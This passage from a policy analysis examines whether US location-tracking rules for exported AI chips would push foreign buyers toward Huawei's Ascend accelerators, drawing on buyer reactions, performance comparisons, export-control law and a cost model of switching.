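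Huawei would also need enough chips to sell. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts Huawei's annual output at 200,000 AI chips and Chinese demand for one Nvidia model, the H20, at 1.8 million. On those figures, Chinese demand for the H20 alone was nine times Huawei's output, which leaves little for customers elsewhere. Beijing could still send some chips abroad for political reasons, and a few prestigious projects would not need many.

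If these figures are roughly right, most buyers have a strong reason to stay with American chips for now. But the American lead matters less to a government that wants a modest chatbot for its civil servants than to a company training the largest models. The lead can also shrink, and a tracking law could easily outlast several generations of chips.

The Huizenga amendment would require Commerce to compare foreign and American chips every year, and would let it waive the tracking requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness. To grant a waiver, Commerce would also have to find that tracking was inconsistent with national security interests and that its other export-control powers had failed to deal with a "sufficient volume" of untracked foreign chips. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with a detailed quantitative justification.

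The waiver would probably come too late to prevent the first losses. By the time untracked foreign chips were available in sufficient volume, some developers would already have written their code for those chips. The waiver might stop more customers from leaving, but it wouldn't necessarily bring those developers back.

### Which customers would leave

The US government would be glad to lose some of the customers that tracking puts off. Location checks may annoy a data-centre operator that keeps its chips where it said it would, but they threaten the whole business of a shell company that plans to send its chips to Shenzhen. The customers most likely to cancel their orders therefore include those who meant to divert the chips, and some lost sales would show that the policy was working.

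The Foundation for American Innovation comes close to this argument when it wonders whether Nvidia and others oppose enforcement because "they are afraid of what we'll find". In July 2025 it complained that Nvidia denied any smuggling was happening. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer denies it. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. That makes Nvidia's earlier denial look bad, but it doesn't show that the company opposed tracking to protect smugglers' orders. It could have opposed the bill because it expected to lose honest customers.

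The selection argument explains more of the lost orders when fewer honest customers leave. In another invented example, 10 of 100 orders come from smugglers, and tracking scares off 8 of those 10. If 3 of the 90 honest customers also leave, smugglers account for 8 of the 11 lost orders, or nearly three-quarters. If 18 honest customers leave, smugglers account for 8 of 26, or less than a third.

Sales figures might help show whether smugglers or honest buyers left. A smuggler who gives up on Nvidia has little reason to buy Huawei chips in Malaysia, because customers in China can get those at home. If smugglers left, Nvidia's Malaysian sales would fall without a matching rise in Huawei's. If honest buyers left, more of the lost orders should go to rivals, although a shortage of Huawei chips could hide this for a while.

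Buyers can have legitimate reasons to object to tracking, though. An intelligence agency may want to keep the location of its computers secret, and a government may want infrastructure that does not depend on US goodwill. Foster said that among scientists he knew who had worked in Europe, Asia and the United States, mistrust of the US government had reached a level he would never have believed. Lawful buyers who share that mistrust could include the national AI projects that are the American export programme's main targets.

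## What buyers outside China object to and what conditions they have accepted

Opponents of a tracking law predict that foreign buyers will resent it. Buyers in several countries had a good opportunity to say so in November 2026, when BIS issued a rule that requires licences to export the most advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The rule also restricts exports to overseas data centres that give Chinese companies access to such chips. Nvidia's software requirement for foreign neoclouds followed at the end of the month.

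Malaysia's prime minister and trade minister both raised questions about the American rules, but neither gave location tracking as a reason not to buy American chips. G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, two state-backed AI companies, did not give that reason either when they announced their plans for Nvidia chips. Buyers elsewhere, perhaps in India, South Korea or Europe, may have done so, but the trade groups named no such buyer in their warnings to Congress.

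### Complaints about licences and lost customers

Malaysia is both a large market for AI chips and a suspected smuggling route. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply with the new rule, and that Malaysia would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements. He wanted Washington to clarify how licensing would work and what the rule meant for operators who sell computing to third parties. He also said that Malaysia had yet to receive evidence of tenants re-exporting chips illegally, and that he wanted names and shipping documents if any had done so. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a similar call for clearer guidance and more support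 for companies.

In parliament on 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by US companies could go only to the United States. "We have no other choice", he said, if Malaysia wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He refused any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The condition he accepted applies to factories, so it is little direct evidence about buying accelerators. But Anwar was willing to let Washington set terms for American companies' products, and a location check on an Nvidia chip is one such term.

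On 17 November, Brazil's government was still assessing the effects of the licence rule (Jornal de Brasília, *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*, 2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, writes that the rule could affect the government's planned purchase of a supercomputer as well as private data centres, because Washington can approve or refuse a sale by its own security criteria. Brazil also hopes to sell computing to foreign customers. In the opinion column *Data center no Brasil*, Souza argues that the rule is aimed at this business and gives the example of a data centre in the state of Ceará for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Brazil could lose such a customer even if no chips were moved from where they were installed.

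Sellers and analysts have said more about tracking than buyers outside China have. CSIS, for example, expects tracking to help rival suppliers but quotes no customer who plans to switch. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois hardware company with a regional hub in Malaysia, complained that the licence rule caused delay and put honest customers who had already passed background checks through "an entirely new layer of compliance". But he was happy to adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software if it would help his customers get approval, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Rudometkin earns money when a sale goes through, so his customers may not share his enthusiasm, but he deals with them directly and would hear their objections.

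### Which worries a location check affects

"Tracking" can mean different things. Avellar separates checks on where a chip is, who has it and what they use it for. A basic ping shows only where the chip is. Buyers and commentators have raised at least five kinds of concern about American chips, and the ping affects each differently.

| Concern | Effect of a basic location check |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of location | Creates it, though BIS already has an address for licensed chips |
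| Exposure of workloads | Leaves it unchanged, unless further requirements follow |
| Remote disablement | Adds no means of disabling a chip, but may increase the fear |
| Sanctions or sudden licence denial | Could worsen it through false alarms or ease it by clearing honest buyers |
| Dependence on one country | Leaves it almost unchanged |

A less precise location check discloses less about where a chip is. Tang and Tran report that members of an expert group convened by the Institute for Security and Technology described early prototypes as accurate to a few hundred miles. That can be too imprecise near a border with China, but Kuala Lumpur is nearly 1,900 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. A coarse check could therefore confirm that a chip in Malaysia is outside China without identifying the data centre.

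Cloud customers have more reason to object to checks on workloads than to checks on chip location. A customer could split one very large training run across ten clusters, so regulators who want to know about such runs might have to lower the threshold for scrutiny by a factor of ten. Cloud companies would then have to compare payments, identities and patterns of use across many accounts. Tang and Tran point out that most of the people under this extra scrutiny would be lawful users such as academic researchers and start-ups. An operator in Johor might lose privacy-conscious customers over such monitoring, but repealing a location requirement would not win them back.

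The November licence rule addresses this problem more directly than a location ping does, because it concerns who uses the chips remotely. Johari expected firms with non-US customers to face more extensive checks on those customers. Some apparent objections to chip tracking may be objections to these customer checks.

Buyers' fear of remote disablement is partly a fear about licences. Nvidia's location software cannot switch off a chip, but a failed check could lead BIS to refuse the operator's next licence, and the operator could then lose access to American hardware.

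Gulf governments also worried about licences in November, after Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia over reports about his personal conduct. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that they were more immediately concerned that the turmoil might make Washington reluctant to approve further chip exports. Huang has since returned, but governments planning data centres years ahead still have to worry about another scandal or change of policy.

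Tracking could reduce this uncertainty for an honest operator. When Johari asked for evidence that Malaysian tenants had re-exported chips, recent location records could have helped settle the question. But the records could also cause false suspicion. CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing signal is not reliable evidence of smuggling. If an operator has 10,000 chips and 2% are off for repairs on an ordinary day, 200 chips will send no signal. Buyers may care more about how much time BIS allows for checks and repairs before a company must report than about whether a ping is accurate to 50 miles or 300.

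### Europe's wish to depend less on America

European technological sovereignty is the aim of running important technology without relying on foreign suppliers that another government can control. The EU's proposed review of its reliance on foreign cloud services and European doubts about the F-35 are part of the debate over this aim, but neither was a response to chip tracking.

Removing the tracking ping from chips would do little to ease concerns about dependence on the United States. A German data centre full of untracked Nvidia accelerators would still depend on American designs, software updates and export policy. A government that wants independence from the United States has a reason to buy fewer of them with or without a tracking law.

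Tracking could still affect the politics, because a chip that reports to a server at Washington's insistence is easier for voters to understand and dislike than export licences, which most never hear about. That would help people in Berlin or Paris who already want public money to go to a European supplier make their case to the public. But CSIS does not cite a European chip buyer who has threatened to switch away from US chips.

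### What G42 and Humain agreed to

The Gulf provides the clearest examples of buyers accepting American conditions. GZERO Media (2024) reported that in December 2024 the US government allowed Microsoft to export advanced chips to its own facility in the UAE, with extensive prohibitions. Microsoft was investing $1.5 billion in G42, which was trying to convince American officials that it could be trusted despite its ties to China.

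The much larger approvals came on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would keep monitoring compliance. Earlier that day Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many as it was now allowed, so it had a strong reason to satisfy BIS and get further approvals.

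The Commerce Department's announcement did not give the requirements, so it is unclear whether the two companies had to accept location checks or only more familiar measures such as security audits and reports on who uses the chips. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called on the department to make the requirements public.

More is known about what G42 has offered. It runs American chips inside what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security and compliance rules that it developed with the US and UAE governments. G42 says the environment has approval under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. The measures include:

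- physical barriers and restrictions on computer access;
- screening of staff and strict limits on who may use the systems;
- continuous monitoring and logging;
- separation of systems to prevent unauthorised use.

In February 2026 G42 announced plans to go further to reassure Washington, according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026). It would verify the location and physical control of its chips, and continuously show who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. G42 also said it intended to use cryptography to track how its clusters used their computing power. These plans go well beyond a ping and include some of the monitoring that trade groups expect to alarm foreign customers. Circuit reported that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the approach could be "unprecedented".

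G42's offer is good evidence that at least one important foreign buyer will accept location checks, but weaker evidence about other buyers. G42 had an unusual need to overcome American suspicion, and it was announcing an intention, so it may end up doing less. It would also run the system itself, under arrangements that the UAE government helped to design. A ministry might accept such a system but reject a check that Congress imposed without consulting it.

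Gulf buyers have continued to make purchases. In July 2026 the US relaxed its export restrictions on the UAE, which gave approved organisations greater access to Nvidia chips. Hancock reports that in October Humain announced plans with Nvidia to deploy around 27,000 GPUs, starting before the end of the year. The easing for the UAE fits the supporters' claim that better safeguards lead to more approvals. But the UAE is also a major investment partner of the US, and the two countries are building a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, so it is hard to tell how much G42's monitoring plans contributed to the easing.

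The US Data Center Validated End-User programme, launched under the Biden administration, authorises exports of advanced chips to data-centre operators that the US government has approved in advance. The programme is voluntary, but participants have to follow rigorous compliance measures, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*. Operators can decide whether more predictable access is worth those measures. Under the Chip Security Act, they would have to accept the checks to get any covered chip.

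### Malaysia's own controls on American chips

Malaysia accepted American conditions and also introduced its own control. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin would need a permit, effective immediately. AFP's *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025) reports that the rule was meant to close regulatory gaps while the government considered adding the chips to its permanent control list.

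The legal text is mostly narrower than the announcement. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that an exporter must give at least 30 days' notice if it knows or has reason to suspect that the chips will support weapons of mass destruction or go to someone involved in making them. The ministry then decides whether the shipment needs a permit. On a literal reading, the directive might not cover a smuggler sending chips to an ordinary Chinese technology company. It is broader in one respect, because it covers chips of any origin, while the announcement covered only those of US origin.

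Where the directive applies, Malaysia's export procedure relies on American controls. The directive's list of covered chips closely follows the American list. Applicants must supply a re-export licence from the country the chips came from and the manufacturer's export-control classification. To ship an Nvidia accelerator out of Malaysia, an exporter therefore needs the US government's permission before Malaysia will consider the application.

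The directive controls the movement of chips across the border but doesn't require recurring checks on them inside Malaysia, so it isn't chip tracking. But Malaysia may soon collect location data too. On 12 November 2026 Johari said the government was considering a law to monitor data-centre operations. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that companies planning data centres would have to disclose each centre's operator, its location and the number of GPUs they would bring in.

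If Malaysia passes such a law, it would struggle to argue that the location of a commercial data centre is too sensitive to record. It could reasonably argue that its own government should hold the record. Washington might avoid some resentment by letting partner governments run the checks and share the results, although it would then have to trust them to report failures.

American pressure also seems to have influenced Malaysia's enforcement. On 12 November Johari said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the cloud company Megaspeed, over claims that it had channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. Less than a week later, after Washington announced the new licence rule, Malaysia was investigating the unit. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

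### Why buyers who accept may still mind

When a buyer accepts conditions and orders American chips, it shows that the chips' advantage over the alternatives outweighs the burden of the conditions, which may still be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American chips are worth $200 million more to each of two buyers than the best alternative. One buyer would pay $1 million to avoid tracking and the other would pay $100 million. Both accept tracking, so an observer can't tell them apart. If a rival improves its chips until the American advantage is only $50 million, the second buyer switches to the rival because avoiding tracking is now worth more than that advantage.

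G42 and Humain could each be either kind of buyer. Their purchases show only that they have accepted American conditions while they badly want Nvidia chips. Malaysia's compliance is limited evidence for the same reason, and Malaysia has also shown interest in Huawei's chips. These examples leave out any buyers who quietly decided not to apply for a licence.

Public complaints are not a reliable measure either, because complaining is easy. Anwar was negotiating with the United States and had put his position to President Trump in Manila shortly before he spoke in parliament. A leader in that situation has reason to sound tough, to get better terms and to reassure voters. Operators waiting for a licence have the opposite incentive, since criticising American security measures could make BIS doubt them, so they may be staying silent about tracking out of caution.

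Voluntary use of monitoring software avoids some of these problems. Operators had installed Fleet Intelligence on more than 100,000 GPUs before Nvidia announced its requirement. But the software is free and helps them monitor the health of their machines, so they may have wanted it for reasons unrelated to location. The total also doesn't show how many of the GPUs were outside the United States.

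The purchases are better evidence than the complaints, because buyers committed large sums while American officials were openly demanding more oversight. A basic location check is therefore unlikely to drive away many buyers in the Gulf or Malaysia while Nvidia's lead is large. The purchases are much weaker evidence of how a European ministry that wants fewer American suppliers would react, or any buyer who can get a nearly equivalent chip elsewhere.

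## Which accelerators a buyer could choose instead

Switching from Nvidia to another American designer would not help a buyer avoid tracking. The Chip Security Act applies to chips according to their export-control classification, which depends on how powerful they are, so accelerators from AMD and Google would face the same rule as Nvidia's. FDD Action describes the bill as a duty on advanced chip manufacturers in general. The bill would exempt chips exported for purposes other than AI. A buyer with modest needs could order an American chip too weak to fall under the controlled codes, but such chips would be little help to anyone building a large AI data centre.

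### Designers in South Korea, Japan and Europe

A government that trusts neither Washington nor Beijing might prefer a supplier from a third country. South Korea has FuriosaAI and Rebellions, Japan has Preferred Networks, and the Netherlands has Axelera AI. Their accelerators are mostly for inference, which means running a finished model, and few customers would train a large new model on them. None of these companies produces nearly as many chips as Nvidia, and far fewer programmers use their software than use Nvidia's CUDA.

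Suppliers of alternative accelerators would struggle to increase production quickly because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce. Large accelerators need HBM, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. In its analysis of Huawei's roadmap, Epoch AI assumes Nvidia will take 52% of the world's HBM supply in 2026.

These chips could also become subject to tracking. The US government already claims authority over some foreign chips because their makers use American software or equipment, and it could extend a tracking rule on the same basis. It could also press South Korea or the Netherlands to adopt a matching rule, as it pressed the Dutch to restrict exports of chipmaking machines. For now, buyers who want large numbers of powerful untracked accelerators have to look mainly to China, especially Huawei.

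### How far behind Huawei is

FDD Action's figures for the American lead, about five times now and seventeen times by 2027, come from *China's AI Chip Deficit* by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. It compares the total processing performance of chips on the roadmaps that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025. This measure counts how many calculations a chip can do per second and gives more weight to more precise ones.

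The performance gap between Nvidia and Huawei chips depends a lot on which chips are compared. In ChinaTalk's interview *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire put the gap at about four times and projected that an Nvidia chip due in the third quarter of 2027 would have 26 times the performance of Huawei's 2027 chip.

The table gives newer figures, mostly from Epoch AI. The 960DT's memory figure comes from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). One PFLOPS is a million billion calculations per second. FP4 is a coarse four-bit number format, useful mainly for inference.

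| Accelerator | FP4 performance | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910C | No native FP4 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | On sale |
| Huawei 950PR | 2 PFLOPS | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | On sale in small volumes |
| Huawei 950DT | 2 PFLOPS | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | Volume supply expected around the end of 2026 |
| Huawei 960DT | About 4 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | First quarter of 2027 |
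| Nvidia B300 | 13.5 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | On sale |
| Nvidia Rubin | About 35 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | Second half of 2026 |

The B300 has 6.75 times the FP4 performance of the 950DT, so McGuire's "five times" was, if anything, a little low. For 2027, Epoch AI projected a gap of about 17.5 times by comparing Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's Ascend 950 (35 ÷ 2 = 17.5), because Huawei had not planned to release the 960 until the end of that year. The projection is close to McGuire's "seventeen" but may not independently support it.

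Huawei has since brought the 960 forward. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If the 960DT doubles the 950's performance, as Huawei promises for each new generation, Rubin would have just under 9 times its performance. The 960PR may reduce that to 4.4 times, because its FP4 performance is double what people had expected, or about 8 PFLOPS, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026).

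On paper, "seventeen" now looks too high for the best chips of late 2027. It may still be about right for the chips a buyer could get in early 2027, when most of Huawei's output will probably still be 950s. Huawei could also miss its dates, and its chips tend to perform worse in practice than on paper. McGuire notes that the 910C was rated at about 80% of the performance of Nvidia's H100-class chips but, in DeepSeek's experience, delivered only about 60%.

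The gap in memory bandwidth is much smaller, with the B300 having only twice as much as the 950DT. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip has to read the model from memory repeatedly, so bandwidth often limits the chip's speed more than raw computing power does. A buyer who wants to run models rather than train them may therefore find Huawei a much closer competitor than the headline ratios suggest.

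### Bigger clusters, bigger electricity bills

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its 910C chips, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 GPUs. Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 910C systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD is supposed to join up to 8,192 chips. At 2 PFLOPS each, those chips would together have about 17 times the FP4 performance of an Nvidia B300 rack, using 114 times as many chips.

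The version Huawei showed in July was much smaller, with 1,024 chips, according to Jin's *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (2026). It has about as much computing power as two Nvidia racks.

Adding up chips also overstates the larger system's performance. In Nvidia's rack, every GPU can exchange data with the others at full speed at the same time. Huawei's 8,192-chip SuperPoD can't do this, so data travelling between distant chips has to share links and may be delayed. Good software can reduce the problem by keeping the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive, but notes that Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well the SuperPoD's network performs.

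Nvidia's B300 does nearly four times as much work per watt as a Huawei card with a slightly slower version of the 950PR. The B300 uses up to 1,400 watts for 13.5 PFLOPS, while the Huawei card is rated at up to 600 watts for about 1.56 PFLOPS. Huawei is improving other parts of the system. New optical connectors should save more than 550 kilowatts in a 960 supernode, enough to run about 900 of the 600-watt cards.

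### What is left after Chinese demand

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 total is far above the 200,000 a year that supporters of the Chip Security Act have quoted. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million much more powerful chips, so Huawei's chips would have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

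Memory is the main bottleneck in Huawei's production of Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if they made nothing else. But Huawei has been relying on a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that should run out this year. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM.

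Chinese customers want nearly everything Huawei can make. The 910C has sold out in China, according to Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026). DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 of the 950DT in a single data centre, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

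Huawei has promised foreign buyers little. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said that supply of its Ascend chips fell far short of demand in China and that the company had no plans for now to expand fully overseas. *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that he urged suppliers to speed up and increase production. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) also reports that Huawei has postponed a global rollout.

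Any large foreign order would leave far fewer chips for buyers in China. Matching the 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips that the US government approved for G42 would take about 236,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips, nearly three-quarters of this year's estimated output.

Other Chinese suppliers have similar problems. Cambricon's new 690 chip has strong specifications, with more than 700 TFLOPS at 16-bit precision and 196 GB of memory, according to a brokerage note quoted in 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*. But Cambricon also needs scarce HBM, and has reportedly raised the 690's price by 20% to 30% in two months. Iluvatar CoreX has doubled its GPU shipments to ByteDance this year, partly by supplying GPUs it had meant to use itself.

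The shortage may last for years. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply about 86% of their home market in 2030, which would still leave some Chinese demand for foreign chips.

### Moving software away from CUDA

Most AI developers write their code in a general framework such as PyTorch. On an Nvidia GPU, CUDA translates that code into operations the chip can run. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. Ordinary PyTorch code may need only small changes to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, but many AI systems also depend on kernels, small programs tuned for a particular make of chip. A team moving to Huawei has to find or write replacements for those kernels and check that the model still gives the right answers. It then has to make the whole system fast again, including the communication between chips.

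The software that runs a model can matter as much as the choice of chip. In one test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia GB300 rack produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of words) per second per GPU with one inference program and 9,228, almost five times as many, with another.

Switching from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips can be hard. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's developer base is also small, with 5,270 monthly active developers according to AsiaOne.

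Moving from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips is getting easier. The Ascend 950 supports the style of parallel programming that CUDA uses, which earlier Ascend chips did not. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released tools that let developers call the same Python functions on Nvidia and Ascend hardware. 虎嗅网 notes that these tools don't move a whole model automatically, and teams still have to optimise and test it.

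A ministry that has no CUDA code of its own and only wants to run one of DeepSeek's public models could switch to a non-US accelerator fairly easily, since DeepSeek has already done much of the work of adapting its models.

### The legal risk of using Ascend chips

A buyer who chose Huawei to avoid US oversight could still break US law. On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025). The Commerce Department soon dropped that phrase, and BIS's formal *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warns only that using the chips "risks violating" the controls.

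The softer wording did not change the legal argument. BIS reasons that Chinese companies probably used American software to design the chips, or equipment based on American technology to make them. Sending the designs to the factory and the finished chips back would then have required US licences, which the companies probably did not have. General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, use, store, finance or service an item if they know that someone broke the export rules in connection with it.

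The guidance gives a non-exhaustive list that includes the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It applies the same reasoning to any Chinese chip powerful enough to fall under the 3A090 code, which would include the 950 series. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* reads the restrictions as covering people outside the United States as well as Americans. The law firm Freshfields adds that having reason to know of a violation can be enough for liability. A foreign buyer would find it hard to plead ignorance now that BIS has published its reasoning. BIS tells buyers to confirm with their supplier that the necessary licences exist, and Huawei would presumably struggle to show that they do.

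The possible penalties include fines, prison and loss of export privileges. Losing export privileges is particularly serious for a data-centre operator that already runs thousands of Nvidia chips, because it could lose access to new ones. A government ministry that uses only Chinese equipment has less to lose, and Washington might hesitate to punish a friendly government. Banks could be more nervous than either, since the prohibition also covers financing.

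### Whether "untracked" means "trusted"

No US law requires Huawei to report where its chips are, but the chips might still have a hidden way to report their location, and someone in China could potentially get access to them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Huawei has long denied that it would spy on customers for Beijing, but several Western governments have restricted its equipment in their mobile networks.

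A foreign security agency may find an openly specified location ping in a US chip easier to inspect than a Huawei Ascend chip. The agency can ask what message the US chip sends, who receives it and how accurate the resulting location is. With an Ascend chip, it would have to look for an undisclosed function that may not exist. It would also have to consider Huawei's software updates and any engineers Huawei sent to help, as the company did for DeepSeek.

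One advantage of Ascend chips is that a buyer could keep its machines offline without having to accept American audits. But it would still depend on a foreign supplier for repairs and replacements, and Beijing could give Chinese companies priority for the next batch.

A country with close ties to Beijing may worry more about American sanctions than Chinese espionage, while Japan would probably worry more about the espionage. The "tracking-free" label that ITI fears would appeal mainly to buyers who already distrust Washington more than Beijing.

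### An illustrative purchase

A buyer that needs 13,500 PFLOPS of FP4 computing power for five years could buy 1,000 tracked Nvidia B300s or avoid tracking by buying 6,750 Ascend 950DTs.

Epoch AI puts an Nvidia B300 at roughly $40,000. Huawei has been quoting more than $37,000 for a 950DT card, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The other inputs are assumptions: 1,400 watts per Nvidia chip, 600 watts per Huawei chip, electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and 20 engineers working for a year at $250,000 each to move the buyer's software from CUDA.

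| | Tracked B300 | Untracked 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1,000 | 6,750 |
| Cost of chips | $40.0 million | $249.8 million |
| Power | 1.4 MW | 4.05 MW |
| Electricity over five years | $6.1 million | $17.7 million |
| Moving the software | $0 | $5.0 million |
| Total | $46.1 million | $272.5 million |

The general condition for switching is

T > n × [g × (P + E) − (Q + F)] + M

where T is the most the buyer would pay to avoid tracking, n is the number of Nvidia chips it needs, and g is the number of Huawei chips that do the work of one Nvidia chip. P and E are the price and lifetime electricity cost of a Huawei chip, Q and F are the same for an Nvidia chip, and M is the cost of moving the software. With the numbers above, T has to exceed about $226 million. That is more than five times the price of the Nvidia chips. The location checks themselves cost too little to affect the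 result.

If a buyer sees a 3% chance that the US government will misuse tracking, choosing a different accelerator makes sense only if the buyer would expect to lose about $7.5 billion from that misuse, and few owners of 1,000 chips have that much at stake.

The answer depends heavily on the performance gap and the price of the Huawei chip. The next table gives the value of T at which switching becomes worthwhile, with everything else unchanged. The lower price, $20,000, is what Epoch AI assumed for the 950DT before the recent increases.

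| Performance gap | Ascend at $37,000 | Ascend at $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 | $652 million | $355 million |
| 6.75 | $226 million | $112 million |
| 4.4 | $133 million | $58 million |
| 2 | $38 million | $4 million |

The top row somewhat overstates the American advantage, because a Rubin chip would cost more and use more power than a B300. The bottom row represents a buyer whose work depends on memory bandwidth, such as a company running a chatbot. At the old price, this buyer would have switched for only $4 million, so a moderate dislike of tracking could have been enough. At the new price, it would need $38 million to switch, nearly the full cost of the Nvidia chips.

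Some buyers could use the cheaper 950PR, which now costs about $12,000. It has the same FP4 performance as the 950DT but much slower memory, so it suits work such as processing long documents before the model starts to answer. For a job that needed only computing power, the threshold would fall from $226 million to about $58 million.

These sums leave out the servers and cabling for 5,750 extra chips, the legal risk, and any performance lost to weaker software, all of which favour Nvidia. They also assume that Huawei can deliver and that the buyer can get an American licence.

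A subsidy could also change the result. With a performance gap of 6.75, a buyer with no objection to tracking would choose the 950DT only if its price fell to about $3,500. No ordinary company would sell at that price for long, but the Chinese government might pay for a small project. Huawei's bid to build data centres in Egypt included 2,008 chips, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (Stan, 2026). Giving away that many chips would cost about $74 million at the quoted price, which Beijing could easily afford. It could not do the same for a customer like Humain, because replacing the 600,000 Nvidia chips that Humain said it planned to buy would take about 4 million 950DTs, more than two and a half times Huawei's estimated output of all Ascend chips this year.

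## China's rejection of Nvidia chips after the tracking proposals

Chinese companies have already switched from Nvidia to domestic chips on the scale that critics of tracking fear elsewhere. The brokerage firm Bernstein estimates that Nvidia had about 40% of China's AI chip market in 2025, roughly level with Huawei. It expects Nvidia's share to fall to around 8% in 2026 and Huawei's to reach about 50%, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In July 2025, during this shift, China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of selling insecure chips and cited American plans to track them.

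China's rejection of Nvidia chips is the closest thing to a real example of what critics of tracking predict. But Beijing also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and was negotiating a trade dispute, and either could explain much of the fall in purchases even without the tracking proposals.

### The summons of July 2025

The accusation concerned the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China after the United States tightened its export controls in 2023. The US government stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and the government allowed the sales again in July. Nvidia asked its manufacturer, TSMC, for 300,000 H20 chipsets, according to a Reuters report cited in DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*, so it seems to have expected many orders.

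On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign chips and devices might contain backdoors that would let the manufacturer control them. Two days later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July.

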